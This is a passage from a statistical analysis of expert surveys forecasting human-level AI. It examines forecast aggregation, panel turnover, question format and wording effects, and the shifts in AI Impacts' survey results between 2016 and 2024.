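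Capistrán and Timmermann tested the methods on simulated forecasts with a pattern of participation based on the SPF. Forty per cent of the simulated forecasters were regulars, who had an 84% chance of answering if they had answered the previous quarter and a 41% chance if they had not. For the others, the chances were 69% and 3%. The next table, from their October 2007 slides on an earlier version of the paper, shows each method's mean squared error divided by that of the simple average, so a figure below 1 is an improvement. All results are for 20 forecasters and 100 periods.

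| Simulated setting | Corrected average, everyone answers | Regression weights, everyone answers | Corrected average, SPF-like turnover | Regression weights, SPF-like turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights are ideal | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Forecasters differ greatly | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| Some forecasts are biased | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.99 |

With turnover, giving each forecaster a separate weight loses nearly all of its advantage. Capistrán and Timmermann explain that estimating regression weights requires a group of forecasters with long overlapping records. In about a third of the periods no such group existed, so they used the simple average, and in the others they had to discard many forecasts. The corrected average uses every answer and requires only two estimates. Filling the gaps before estimating weights improved modestly on the simple average in six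 of their seven settings.

They then applied the methods to SPF forecasts of 14 economic variables, from one to four quarters ahead, with data going back to 1981. They used the first 30 forecasts to estimate the initial weights and judged the methods on the 74 to 77 that followed. The simple average beat most of the alternatives, including the gap-filling method that had done fairly well in the simulations. The refined version of the corrected average beat the simple average for close to half the variables, including consumer prices and unemployment. They did not test whether these gains were statistically significant.

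Later work has also found the simple average hard to improve on. Zhao (2015), in *The Robustness of Forecast Combination in Unstable Environments*, cites research by Kajal Lahiri and colleagues in which the simple average remained among the most effective ways to combine SPF forecasts, even compared with newer algorithms. In Zhao's own simulations with 30 equally accurate forecasters, one family of these algorithms could produce mean squared errors five to ten times as large as the simple average's. Zhao suggests averaging forecasters with similar records into groups and then weighting the groups, which also leaves fewer gaps because a group has a forecast whenever any of its members answers. Grouping gave notably larger gains on the SPF than Lahiri and colleagues had found.

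*Bayesian updating rules for entry and exit of forecast* (McAlinn, 2020) develops rules for revising a combined forecast when people or models join or leave. The 2026 paper on sporadic participation in the ECB's survey has a similar aim.

### An accurate forecast is not a measure of belief

Most of these methods use later outcomes to assess forecasters, so they are unsuitable for measuring how expert opinion has changed. When Capistrán and Timmermann's correction turns an average forecast of 3% into 2.5%, the new figure may be closer to the eventual inflation rate, but it no longer represents the panel's opinion. If β is 0.9 and every member raises their forecast by one point, the corrected average rises by only 0.9 points. Giving less weight to people with poor records is also unjustified in a survey of opinion, because their opinions are part of what the survey is meant to measure.

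Estimating the correction also requires known outcomes. A survey that regularly asks for next year's scores on AI benchmarks will accumulate them, and after enough rounds its organisers could estimate whether experts tend to expect too much or too little. Forecasts of human-level AI have no outcome yet and will eventually have only one, which is not enough to estimate both α and β. An analyst could use the correction estimated from benchmark forecasts, but would have to assume that experts make the same kind of error about next year's test scores as about a milestone that may be decades away.

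Methods for filling in missing answers can be used without outcome data, so they are more relevant to comparing rounds. Fixed effects are a better starting point than Capistrán and Timmermann's algorithm because they account for how other members' forecasts moved while someone was absent.

Engelberg and colleagues object that Capistrán and Timmermann make no assumption about how forecasters enter and leave that would justify using past results to predict future outcomes. A correction estimated from one group might not suit the next. Engelberg and colleagues suggest that some form of stability in entry and exit might be enough. The members would not have to be a random sample. If the people who reply tend to forecast half a point too high, and the survey keeps attracting similar people, the constant will remove the error.

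Capistrán and Timmermann also tested each method on outcomes it had not yet used. Their results are reasonable evidence that turnover in the SPF did not ruin the correction during those years. They are weaker evidence that the correction would work in a survey that suddenly recruits many new members, as the SPF did in 1995 and 2005. Zhu asked how the method would perform under sudden breaks in *Discussion of “Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts”*.

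Nobody can defend a filled-in opinion about human-level AI in the same way, because no later event will reveal what an absent expert believed. An analyst can, however, hide some of the answers the survey did receive, fill them in by the same method and compare the results with the real answers. A method that fails this test is not worth using. Passing it shows only that the method works for people who reply, so organisers would still need to persuade some absentees to answer.

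## What else moves the median between rounds?

Even if the same people answered every round, the medians might not be comparable. A forecast date can move simply because a year has passed. Analysts may also summarise the answers differently, organisers may change the question, and people may answer differently because they have answered before.

### A year passes and nothing happens

Experts can forecast a milestone as a calendar date, such as 2045, or as a number of years from now, such as 20. The choice affects how large a change between rounds looks. ESPAI asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Its combined 50% date for HLMI moved 19 years earlier, from 2061 in the 2016 round to 2042 in the 2024 round. Portfolio also describes this change as a fall from 45 years away to 18, which is 27 years.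 The extra eight years are the time between the two surveys.

If an expert learns nothing new between rounds, the reasoning behind the forecast determines whether its date or the number of years remaining stays the same, so neither is always the right measure to compare. Suppose an expert thinks that a milestone has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, provided it has not arrived already. The chance that it is still missing after n years is 0.966<sup>n</sup>, which falls to one half at about n = 20, so in 2025 the expert's median is 2045. If the milestone has not arrived by 2026 and the expert still gives it 3.4% a year, the median is now 2046. The date moves one year later every year, although the expert's view of AI has not changed. If an expert instead expects the milestone in 2045 because a known series of steps will take until then, the date stays the same and the number of years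 remaining shrinks.

Most people are probably somewhere in between. If h is the chance of arrival per year, given that the milestone has not arrived yet, a short wait without the event moves the median date later by about

h(now) / h(median date)

years for every year that passes. With a constant chance, the ratio is one. An expert who thinks arrival four times as likely in a year around 2045 as it is this year would move their date by only about three months. If the yearly chance falls over time, as it might for someone who thinks that current methods will succeed soon or not at all, the date moves by more than a year.

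A median date can stay the same even when respondents have revised their views. The HLMI date hardly moved in the six years between the first two ESPAI rounds. If all the respondents had believed in a constant yearly chance of HLMI, their date should have moved six years later in the absence of news, so a nearly unchanged date would mean that they had raised their estimate of that chance. If they had fixed dates in mind, there would have been little or no revision. The published dates do not show which description fits better.

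A preference for round numbers can also move the median date later between rounds, even if respondents have no theory of AI progress. Half of ESPAI's respondents estimate how many years away a milestone is, and in 2023 their median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was exactly 20 years. Someone who answers "20" in every round, because it is a comfortable number for something fairly distant, forecasts a later calendar date each time.

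Economists deal with a similar problem by distinguishing *fixed-event* from *fixed-horizon* forecasts. The SPF's probability questions about growth and inflation are fixed-event because they concern the current and next calendar years. *Survey Design and Professional Forecasters* (Knüppel and Pavlova, 2026) explains that the horizon of these forecasts shrinks with each quarterly round. By the last quarter, forecasters already have data for much of the year, so they can be surer of the result without having changed their view of the economy. Knüppel and Pavlova remove this seasonal pattern by estimating a separate average for each quarter. Comparing first-quarter surveys only with other first-quarter surveys, as Engelberg and colleagues did, also works. A fixed-horizon question, such as one about the next twelve months, keeps the horizon constant.

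For AI milestones, "by 2035" is a fixed-event question and "within ten years" is a fixed-horizon one. In 2025, an expert who thinks a milestone has a 3.4% chance of being reached each year would give both a 29% chance. In 2030, the same expert would still give "within ten years" 29% but "by 2035" only 16%. A fall in the share of experts who expect a milestone by a fixed date is therefore weak evidence of growing scepticism, especially when the date is close.

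### The middle expert and the average curve

The panel median and the 50% year of the averaged curve can move by different amounts, or one can move while the other does not. Suppose three people each assume a constant yearly chance that the milestone arrives, with medians 5, 20 and 100 years away. A person with a median of m years gives a probability of 1 − 2<sup>−t/m</sup> that it arrives within t years. The average of the three curves reaches 50% at about 18 years. The table shows what happens when one of the three changes their mind.

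| Personal medians (years away) | Panel median | 50% point of averaged curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 20, 100 | 20 | 18 |
| 5, 20, 500 | 20 | 21 |
| 5, 20, never | 20 | 23 |
| 5, 10, 100 | 10 | 13 |

When the most sceptical person moves from 100 years to 500, the panel median stays the same because the order of the answers does not change. The averaged curve's median moves by three years, because that person now gives a lower probability to every date. When the middle person moves from 20 years to 10, the panel median moves by the full 10 years and the averaged curve's median by only half that. Both measures are valid, but a reader who compares one round's panel median with another round's averaged curve could find a change where there was none, since the two already differ by two years in the first row.

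The published ESPAI dates depend on several other choices, which Tom Adamczewski examined in a 2024 reanalysis for AI Impacts of the 2023 answers. Each respondent gives three points on a curve, for example the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event. The original method fits a gamma distribution, a family of smooth curves with two adjustable numbers, to each person's points and then averages the curves. Adamczewski made three changes that affect the result. He used flexible curves that pass through all three points, took the median probability in each year instead of the mean, and pooled the question about all tasks (HLMI) with a separate question about all occupations.

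| Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The headline date moves from 2047 to 2073 with the same answers from the same people. This 26-year shift is twice as large as the fall between the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

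The type of curve explains very little of this. A gamma curve often cannot pass through all three points, and it then tends to fit two of them and miss the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years of the survey, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The badly fitted point was always the 10% or the 90% one, never the middle one, and Adamczewski found that changing the family of curves or the measure of fit made at most a small difference to the combined result. He says he does not fully understand why the effect is so small.

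Pooling the two questions accounts for at least ten of the 26 years. In the raw answers, people who named years gave a median of 20 years, or 2043, for a 50% chance of HLMI. Among people who gave probabilities for set years, the median chance was 50% at 40 years, or 2063. The median of the two groups combined must lie between those dates, whatever curves the analyst fits, so only the answers about occupations can have moved the pooled median to 2073.

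Taking the median instead of the mean changes the combined forecast most away from the middle of the curve. For every milestone that Adamczewski plotted, the median curve starts below the mean and later rises above it, which makes the combined forecast look more confident. The time between a 20% and an 80% chance of HLMI is 79 years in the original result and 55 in his. The two methods differ most where opinion is polarised. For the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100, one large cluster of respondents is near 0% and another near 100%, so very few gave an answer close to the mean.

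Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it mainly because it gives the same answer whether one combines probabilities or years. He is much more confident that any combined figure should be shown with the spread of views. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

When comparing rounds, using the same method every time matters more than choosing the best one. AI Impacts planned to use Adamczewski's code in future rounds, and both the code and the 2023 answers are public, so anyone who adopts a new method can also run the old answers through it. Small discrepancies between publications are also worth checking. The 2022 date for HLMI is 2060 in the organisers' journal article and 2059 in Portfolio's account of the 2024 round. Adamczewski's run of the original method gave 2110 for the automation of all occupations, but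 the published date was 2116.

### "Never", and dates beyond the last question

A median can move between rounds if the organiser drops answers of "never" in one round and ranks them last in another. Suppose 10 of 100 experts say "never". Ranking those answers last puts the median at about the 56th percentile of the 90 experts who gave a date. Dropping them puts it at the 50th percentile, which is five answers earlier. If two answers fall in each year around that point, the difference is two and a half years.

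Surveys that offer ranges as answers avoid some of this trouble. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports, in Romanian, on a survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. In that survey, 22.3% said that artificial general intelligence already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it could not be built. The median answer is in the range of three to five years, and finding it doesn't require assigning a year to "cannot be built". However, a range can hide a revision of a year or two.

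The ESPAI respondents who give probabilities for set years present a harder problem, because many of them never give a probability as high as 50%. In 2023, their median probabilities that machines would be able to do all occupations within 10, 20 and 50 years were 0%, 2% and 10%. For most of them, the analyst therefore has to extrapolate the date of a 50% chance.

Such extrapolations can differ greatly. A constant yearly chance that gives 10% by year 50 reaches 50% after about 330 years. A Weibull curve, which allows the yearly chance to rise, can match both the 2% and the 10%, and it reaches 50% after about 140 years. The respondent gave no reason to prefer either curve. Adamczewski also tried Weibull curves and saw little effect on the combined result, which is reassuring about that dataset, but the extrapolated dates are still not the respondents' own answers. An organiser could instead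 report that the median is "later than 2073", or report the share of respondents who give at least a 50% chance by then.

People asked for a number of years can enter one of any size, and a few huge answers can distort the mean. When asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of all occupations being automated, respondents gave a mean answer of about 784,000 years and a median of 70. This is why researchers generally don't average the years directly.

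Probabilities of exactly 0% or 100% cause a similar difficulty for another popular method, the geometric mean of odds. This method gives more weight to extreme views than an ordinary average does. If two people answer 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric method gives 3.2%. If the lower answer drops to 0.1%, the average falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric result falls to 1.0%. If anyone answers 0%, the result is 0% whatever the others answer, unless someone answers 100%, which makes it undefined. An analyst can cap the extreme answers at, say, 1% and 99%, but Adamczewski found that the choice of cap greatly affects the result, and he rejected the method for headline figures.

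### Different questions, different dates

ESPAI includes an experiment that measures the effect of question format. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, get a *fixed-probabilities* format, which asks for the number of years until the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half get a *fixed-years* format, which asks for the chance within 10, 20 and usually 50 years (40 for HLMI). Each person sees only one format throughout. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the halves must come from the format and not from who the respondents are.

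The question format makes a large difference. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that in 2023 the 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away among respondents given fixed probabilities and 34 years away among those given fixed years. The fixed-years format also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022. The difference also appears for nearer, more concrete milestones. For the job of retail salesperson, the median respondent in the fixed-years format gave a 50% chance by 2043, while 85% of respondents in the other format put the 50% date at 2043 or earlier.

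The published date combines both halves, so it depends on how many answers come from each. A rough model assumes that the average view in each half is a constant yearly chance, with a median of 17 years for the fixed-probabilities half and 34 years for the other. An equal mix then reaches 50% after about 24 years, which happens to match the published figure. If 70% of the answers came from the fixed-probabilities half, the mix would reach 50% after about 21 years. The date could therefore shift by three years if people found one format more tiresome than before and gave up on it. Organisers can prevent this by giving each format the same weight in every round.

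Wording has an even larger effect than format. For the 2024 round, Portfolio reports a combined 50% date of 2042 for HLMI but 2098 for the automation of all occupations, a gap of 56 years. The gap is odd because occupations are made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ so much, but they point to two differences between the questions besides the definitions. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. And before answering about all occupations, respondents give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of the hardest case first may well lead people to name a later date for all occupations.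 Neither explanation has been tested separately, though organisers could test the second by giving some respondents the HLMI question after the list of jobs.

Readers who see a date mostly see only the earlier one, for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and the other 13 gave neither.

Repeating the same wording removes the most obvious danger, comparing an HLMI date from one round with an occupations date from another. But the size of a change can still depend on the wording. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the occupations date moved 48 years earlier. The shared direction is good evidence that views moved, but the 13-year figure applies only to the HLMI question. The way organisers describe a question afterwards can matter too. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP the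 Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the Forecasting Research Institute reworded part of a LEAP report after critics objected that it presented a forecast of what panelists would say as a plain probability.

The design of a survey form can affect even professional forecasters' answers. The SPF asks them to spread 100% over ranges, or *bins*, for inflation and growth, and its organisers have changed the bins several times. In 1992 they halved the bin width for both variables from 2 percentage points to 1, and in 2014 they halved it again for inflation as measured by the GDP deflator, a broad price index. Knüppel and Pavlova show that measured uncertainty dropped sharply at each of these changes and stayed lower.

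The survey also asks about two other measures of inflation, core CPI and core PCE, whose bins did not change in 2014. Uncertainty about those two was stable around that time, and actual inflation did not become noticeably steadier by any of the three measures, so the new bins are the most likely cause of the drop. Earlier research cited by Knüppel and Pavlova found that forecasters used five of the narrower bins on average, where they had used four of the old ones. They would have needed about eight if they had simply been recording a distribution they already had in mind. The range of inflation their answers covered shrank from about 4 percentage points to about 2.5.

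The 2020 change is harder to interpret because the organisers widened the bins for economic growth, with the widest closed bin spanning 6 points, just as the pandemic made growth much less predictable. Measured uncertainty jumped, and some of that increase was surely real. Organisers who need to change a form would do better to give the old and new versions to random halves of the panel for at least one round, as ESPAI does with its two formats.

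These results concern uncertainty, not the median forecast, and they don't affect the comparisons by Engelberg and colleagues, who chose a period when the bins didn't change. But they suggest a risk for AI surveys that ask for probabilities by set years. If the organisers replaced 10, 20 and 50 years with 5, 10 and 20, some respondents might spread their answers over the new dates much as they had over the old ones, and the panel would seem to expect the milestone sooner.

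### Answering the same question again

Matched comparisons have their own weakness, because stayers have answered the question before. If answering once changes how people answer the next time, the matched change will include that effect, which survey researchers call *panel conditioning*.

Kim and Binder (2023), in *Learning-through-Survey in Inflation Expectations*, found a large effect in the New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations. This survey questions about 1,300 American households a month. Each can take part for up to twelve months in a row, and about 150 are new each month. Kim and Binder added one term to the fixed-effects model that can also fill in missing forecasts:

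y<sub>its</sub> = δ<sub>t</sub> + α<sub>i</sub> + β<sub>s</sub> + e<sub>its</sub>

The new term, β<sub>s</sub>, is the effect of being in the s-th interview rather than the first. The other terms are again the general level of forecasts, the person's usual distance from it, and the remainder. To keep dropouts from distorting the result, the main estimates include only people who completed all twelve interviews, but other samples gave similar results.

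Forecasts of inflation over the next year were 1.2 percentage points lower in the second interview than in the first, and 2.6 points lower by the twelfth. People also became about a third less uncertain. The median fell by about as much as the mean, so a few extreme first answers don't explain the drop. The forecasts also became more accurate, since consumers usually overestimate inflation.

Kim and Binder think that the first interview prompts people to notice prices and news about inflation. But they can't rule out that people's beliefs stay the same and they only get better at expressing them. If people learn, their later answers no longer represent people who haven't been interviewed, but if they only get better at answering, those answers represent the public better than their first ones. *What's happening with inflation expectations* (2025) argues that nobody should use answers from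 after the first interview. That seems too strong while the second explanation is still possible, and Kim and Binder want to keep the panel.

Steady turnover cancels the effect of experience out of any change in the results only if that effect has a constant size. The survey's designers have argued that it cancels out because the mix of new and experienced respondents is the same every month, but the size of the effect varies. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, new respondents expected 11.5% inflation on average and experienced ones 2.4%. When oil prices halved in 2014 and early 2015, the expectations of new respondents reacted about 50% more strongly to petrol prices than those of the most experienced. In the University of Michigan's consumer survey, repeat respondents usually expect less inflation than new ones, but in 2021, as inflation was rising, they expected more.

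Experts' forecasts probably change much less than households' do. Within the New York survey, the effect was smaller for people with more education and higher incomes, for retirees, and for those who understood how inflation affects savings. It was also much smaller for questions about people's own earnings, which they follow anyway. In a quarterly survey of American firms, executives' forecasts were only 0.2 to 0.33 points lower after six months, compared with about 2.2 points for households. Longer gaps between interviews also seem to reduce the effect. The Michigan survey interviews people twice, six months apart, and the average difference is 0.3 points.

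The SPF offers more direct evidence. Clements found that newcomers' average inflation forecasts were within 0.01 points of other members'. If taking part lowered experts' forecasts as much as it lowers executives', newcomers' forecasts should be noticeably higher than other members', unless the Fed happened to recruit people who already expected lower inflation.

AI experts may not resemble the SPF's members in this respect. Economists on the SPF forecast inflation for a living before they join, but a machine-learning researcher may never have put a probability on a date for HLMI, and a first attempt may be closer to a consumer's guess than to a professional forecast. LEAP also runs its rounds monthly, as the New York Fed does. The direction of any effect is hard to predict, because experts cannot look up the right answer as consumers can look up inflation. Conditioning should matter little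 in ESPAI, which invites a new sample each time. But it is another possible reason why the 2016 respondents who answered again in 2019 gave later dates while other researchers did not, although three years is a long time for the effect of one questionnaire to last.

Kim and Binder suggest recruiting more newcomers in each round and inviting only some of them back. An expert panel could also randomly assign new recruits to start now or six months later. When the late starters give their first answers, any systematic difference between the two groups would come from the early starters' previous participation, provided few people in either group had dropped out.

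## What do the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 to 2024 show?

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers four times when they expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the combined 50% date has been earlier each time. The date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year and another five years earlier by the end of 2024.

| Round | Survey dates | Whom the organisers invited | Invitations | Responses | Response rate | 50% date for HLMI |
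|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | 2015 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2022 | June to August 2022 | Half of the 2021 authors at NeurIPS and ICML, chosen at random | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
| 2023 | October 2023 | 2022 authors at six venues | 20,066 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 2023 authors at the same six venues | 19,874 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% | 2042 |

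*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round's results, and Grace and colleagues cover the next two. AI Impacts published its report on the 2024 round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. The figures in the last row are from Portfolio's account of that report. The six venues are the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR. The number of invitations for 2022 is estimated from the number of responses and the response rate.

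The 2023 and 2024 response rates use different denominators. For 2023, Grace and colleagues exclude 1,607 emails that bounced or failed, leaving 18,459 working addresses. Dividing by all 20,066 addresses, as the 2024 figure does, gives 14% for 2023. The drop to 10% in 2024 is therefore a little smaller than it looks, but the share of invited people who replied still fell by about a quarter.

In 2024 the organisers also found that they had invited 472 of the 2,052 respondents by mistake, and left them out of the analysis. The same mistake could also have happened in 2023. For that round they took about 21,800 names from publications, then searched those publications, other papers and elsewhere for email addresses, which could easily turn up a different person with the same name. Grace and colleagues list exclusions for faulty answers in 2023, but none for mistaken invitations. If the 2023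 results include a similar share of people outside the intended group, the two latest rounds are less alike than the table suggests.

The 2022 survey's date appears as both 2059 and 2060 because the organisers recalculated it. AI Impacts originally published 2059, which changed after small code changes and better data cleaning, according to a footnote in the 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues. Portfolio's series uses the old figure, so it shows a fall of 12 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys instead of 13. 2060 is the better figure for measuring change because the organisers calculated it alongside the 2023 survey's date.

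### A new set of authors each time

The surveys cover people who had recently published at certain venues, and that group changes every year. The field grew so fast after 2016 that the first two rounds mostly covered different researchers. If about 4,300 people were half of the 2021 authors at NeurIPS and ICML, there were about 8,600 authors in total. Even if everyone invited in 2016 had still been publishing there, they would have made up less than a fifth of that total. The nearly identical dates of 2061 and 2060 therefore do not show that the same researchers kept their forecasts for six years.

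Grace and colleagues mention that many researchers had taken the survey before, but the published results do not separate them from first-time respondents. The organisers send each person a private link, so they may be able to identify repeat respondents and, if so, could publish how those people's answers changed between rounds.

The organisers also give each person only some of the questions, so the HLMI date is based on fewer people than the total number of respondents. The HLMI question had 259 respondents in 2016, 461 in 2022 and 1,714 in 2023. In those years, 97, 202 and 774 people answered the separate question about automating all occupations.

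### Did the wider sample cause the fall from 2022 to 2023?

The largest move in the series came in the round when the organisers expanded the survey from two venues to six. If researchers at the four new venues expected HLMI much sooner than those at NeurIPS and ICML, adding them could have brought the median date forward by itself.

Grace and colleagues tested this by comparing the two groups within the 2023 survey. Of the 3,270 people who opened it, 1,895 (58%) had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and the other 1,375 had published only at the new venues. The groups' 50% dates for HLMI were about three months apart. For 35 of the 38 milestones compared, the groups' dates were less than seven months apart. The largest gap was about six years, for the automation of all occupations, where the combined date had fallen by 48 years.

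These figures make it very unlikely that the new venues caused the whole fall from 2022. Averaging two groups' curves gives a 50% date between the groups' own dates. The combined date was 2047, so the date for NeurIPS and ICML authors alone must have been within about three months of it, which means their date also fell by about 13 years. For the new venues to have caused the whole fall, people who published only there would have needed to expect HLMI more than 20 years sooner than the others.

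Grace and colleagues do not report the like-for-like change or its margin of error. Their anonymised data are public, so an outside analyst could calculate both if the files record where each respondent published. The analyst would keep only the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, clean both years' answers by the same rules, and give the two question formats equal weight in each year. Resampling respondents, with each person's answers kept together, would then give an interval for the change. The analyst could also check whether the narrower milestones moved by similar amounts in this group.

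A change in the mix of question formats can't explain the fall either. In 2023, 875 people answered one format and 837 the other. Even the format that produces later dates gave a date of 2057 for HLMI, 34 years away, which is earlier than the combined date of 2060 from the year before.

### Did other dates fall too?

If researchers had become more optimistic about AI in general, their dates for other milestones should have moved too. Grace and colleagues tested the changes among people who gave the number of years until a milestone had a 50% chance of being reached. They used Yuen's test, which compares averages after removing the highest and lowest answers. The table gives some of the results. A positive number means respondents expected the milestone in fewer years in 2023 than in 2022.

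| Milestone | Fall in years remaining | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 12.5 | 7.6 to 17.4 |
| Automation of all occupations | 37.5 | 13.1 to 62.0 |
| Automation of AI researchers | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| Writing a bestselling novel or story | 6.1 | 2.4 to 9.7 |
| Automation of surgeons | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| Automation of retail salespeople | 3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| Automation of truck drivers | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 |
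| Proving publishable theorems | −0.1 | −7.4 to 7.2 |

People answered in years from the date of the survey, so a little over one year of each fall is the time between rounds. After subtracting this, the falls for HLMI, for all occupations and for AI researchers are still clear, but the evidence from the narrower tasks is much weaker. Seven of the 32 tasks show a statistically significant fall in years remaining, when chance alone would produce one or two. In calendar dates, only the fall for the bestselling novel would clearly be significant.

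With both question formats combined, the dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, and the average move was 1.0 years earlier. Grace and colleagues report a standard error of 0.18 years for that average. The usual formula, applied to 32 tasks with a standard deviation of 2.0 years, gives 0.35, which puts the average move nearly three standard errors from zero. Even 0.35 may be too low, because each person answered questions about four tasks, and one unusually optimistic respondent could affect all four.

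A one-year shift is small compared with a 13-year shift, but people already expected these tasks much sooner. The 2023 respondents gave all but six of the survey's 39 tasks at least an even chance within ten years. A task that people expect in 2030 cannot move 13 years earlier. If a task was expected ten years away in 2022 and its expected date then moved one year earlier, it was less than eight years away by October 2023.

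The changes since 2016 are less consistent. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare with the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys and three had earlier ones. The 50% date for automating all occupations moved from 2138 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in 2022, then to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. The date for a 10% chance of HLMI was 2025 in the 2016 survey, 2029 in the 2022 survey and 2027 in the 2023 survey.

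Nearly all the movement that newspapers describe as eight years of shortening timelines happened between the last two rounds. From 2016 to 2022, the HLMI date stayed about the same and several other forecasts moved later. When AI Impacts announced the 2023 results, it said the forecasts had moved one to five decades earlier since 2022. That is a fairer summary than 13 years alone because it covers both questions about human-level performance.

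### How far could a change in who replies move the date?

Respondents' answers barely differed by venue but differed greatly by where they had studied. In the 2016 survey, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia put a 50% chance of HLMI 30 years away, while those with degrees from North America put it 74 years away. In 2023, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than all other respondents. The two gaps are not directly comparable because the 2023 comparison group also includes people who studied in Europe and elsewhere, and the 2016 figures come from small groups. But Grace and colleagues found a significant difference between the Asian and North American groups in all three rounds they studied.

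With such a gap, the combined date can change because a larger share of respondents comes from one region. The effect is roughly the gap multiplied by the change in that group's share. If Asian-educated researchers went from 40% to 50% of respondents, an 11-year gap would make the combined date about one year earlier.

| Gap between Asian-educated respondents and others | Effect of a 10-point rise in their share | Rise needed for a 5-year fall | Rise needed for a 13-year fall |
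|---|---|---|---|
| 11 years | 1.1 years | 45 points | impossible |
| 44 years | 4.4 years | 11 points | 30 points |

The smaller gap is the better guide to the recent rounds because it comes from the 2023 survey's much larger sample. With a gap of that size, even a change from no Asian-educated respondents to only Asian-educated respondents could not produce a 13-year fall. The regional mix is a more serious problem when comparing 2016 with 2022. If the gap really was 44 years in 2016 and the Asian-educated share then rose by ten percentage points, the forecast date should have moved about four years earlier without any change in views. In that case, an almost unchanged date could mean that forecasts within each region moved later.

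Organisers could remove this doubt by publishing each region's forecast date in every round, or by weighting all rounds to the same regional mix. About 39% of the 2023 respondents whose region is known had studied in Asia.

The 2023 survey found no significant relationship between HLMI dates and either citations or time in the field, but each of the groups compared contained only 36 to 65 people. If forecasts are as spread out as in the earlier examples, with 2% of answers per year near the median, the difference between the medians of two groups of 50 has a standard error of about five years, so a real gap of seven or eight years between junior and senior researchers could easily go unnoticed.

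### What the checks on participation can detect

About 85% of the people who received a working invitation in 2023 did not answer. The organisers tried to keep people's opinions about AI from affecting whether they answered. They described the topic only as the future of AI progress, sent at least four reminders, and offered $50 or an equivalent reward for a survey that took around 16 minutes. In a pilot, people who were offered money were much more likely to reply. Payment should help by attracting people with no particular interest in the subject.

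Vague invitations become less useful as a survey becomes better known. According to AI Impacts, the first ESPAI paper was the 16th "most discussed" in the world in 2017. The 2023 emails also linked to earlier rounds and named some of the organisers, so recipients could find out what the questions would be about. Researchers who chose to take part in 2016 probably knew less about the survey than later participants did.

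To look for bias, Grace and colleagues used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents.

| Group | How common or likely to respond |
|---|---|
| People working in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents |
| People with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average |
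| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average |

Most of these traits had no significant relationship with people's answers about HLMI, so the differences should matter little. Region did, but its effect appears small. People educated in Asia made up 39% of respondents. If they responded at 84% of the average rate, they made up about 46% of everyone invited, and correcting for this would make the forecast date less than a year earlier. This estimate is rough because living in Asia is not the same as having studied there.

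This check covers only what the organisers could find in public sources, so it cannot show whether, among people with similar careers, those who expect HLMI soon are more likely to answer. Sarma and colleagues similarly warn that surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

The organisers' one piece of evidence about interest in the subject is that only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and 10.3% said the same about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Even if everyone in the first group had been certain that HLMI would arrive by 2047, removing them would lower the average probability for that year only from 50% to about 46%.

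Counting only people who gave the top answer defines interest narrowly, however. In the same survey, 1,113 people, or about 40% of respondents, had thought about the social impact "a lot" or "a great deal". Their median probability of AI causing human extinction or a similar disaster was 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about the social impact. Nobody knows how much thought the non-respondents had given the matter, so the survey cannot show whether interested people were more likely to reply.

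The pilot could provide a better test. The organisers randomly chose one group of about 1,000 people to be offered payment and another of the same size to be offered none. If the people who replied because of the money held different views, the two groups' average forecasts should differ. With perhaps 100 to 200 replies in each group, only a large difference would be visible. The organisers also later offered payment to the unpaid group, so only the answers it gave before then would count. It would be worth repeating the experiment in a future round with several thousand people in each group.

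Some answers are also missing because people did not finish the survey. In 2022, 27% of those who began it did not finish, compared with 5% in 2023. People who give up partway may be less interested in the subject than those who continue, so the 2022 answers to later questions may come from a more selected group than the 2023 answers do.

### Researchers whose employers publish less

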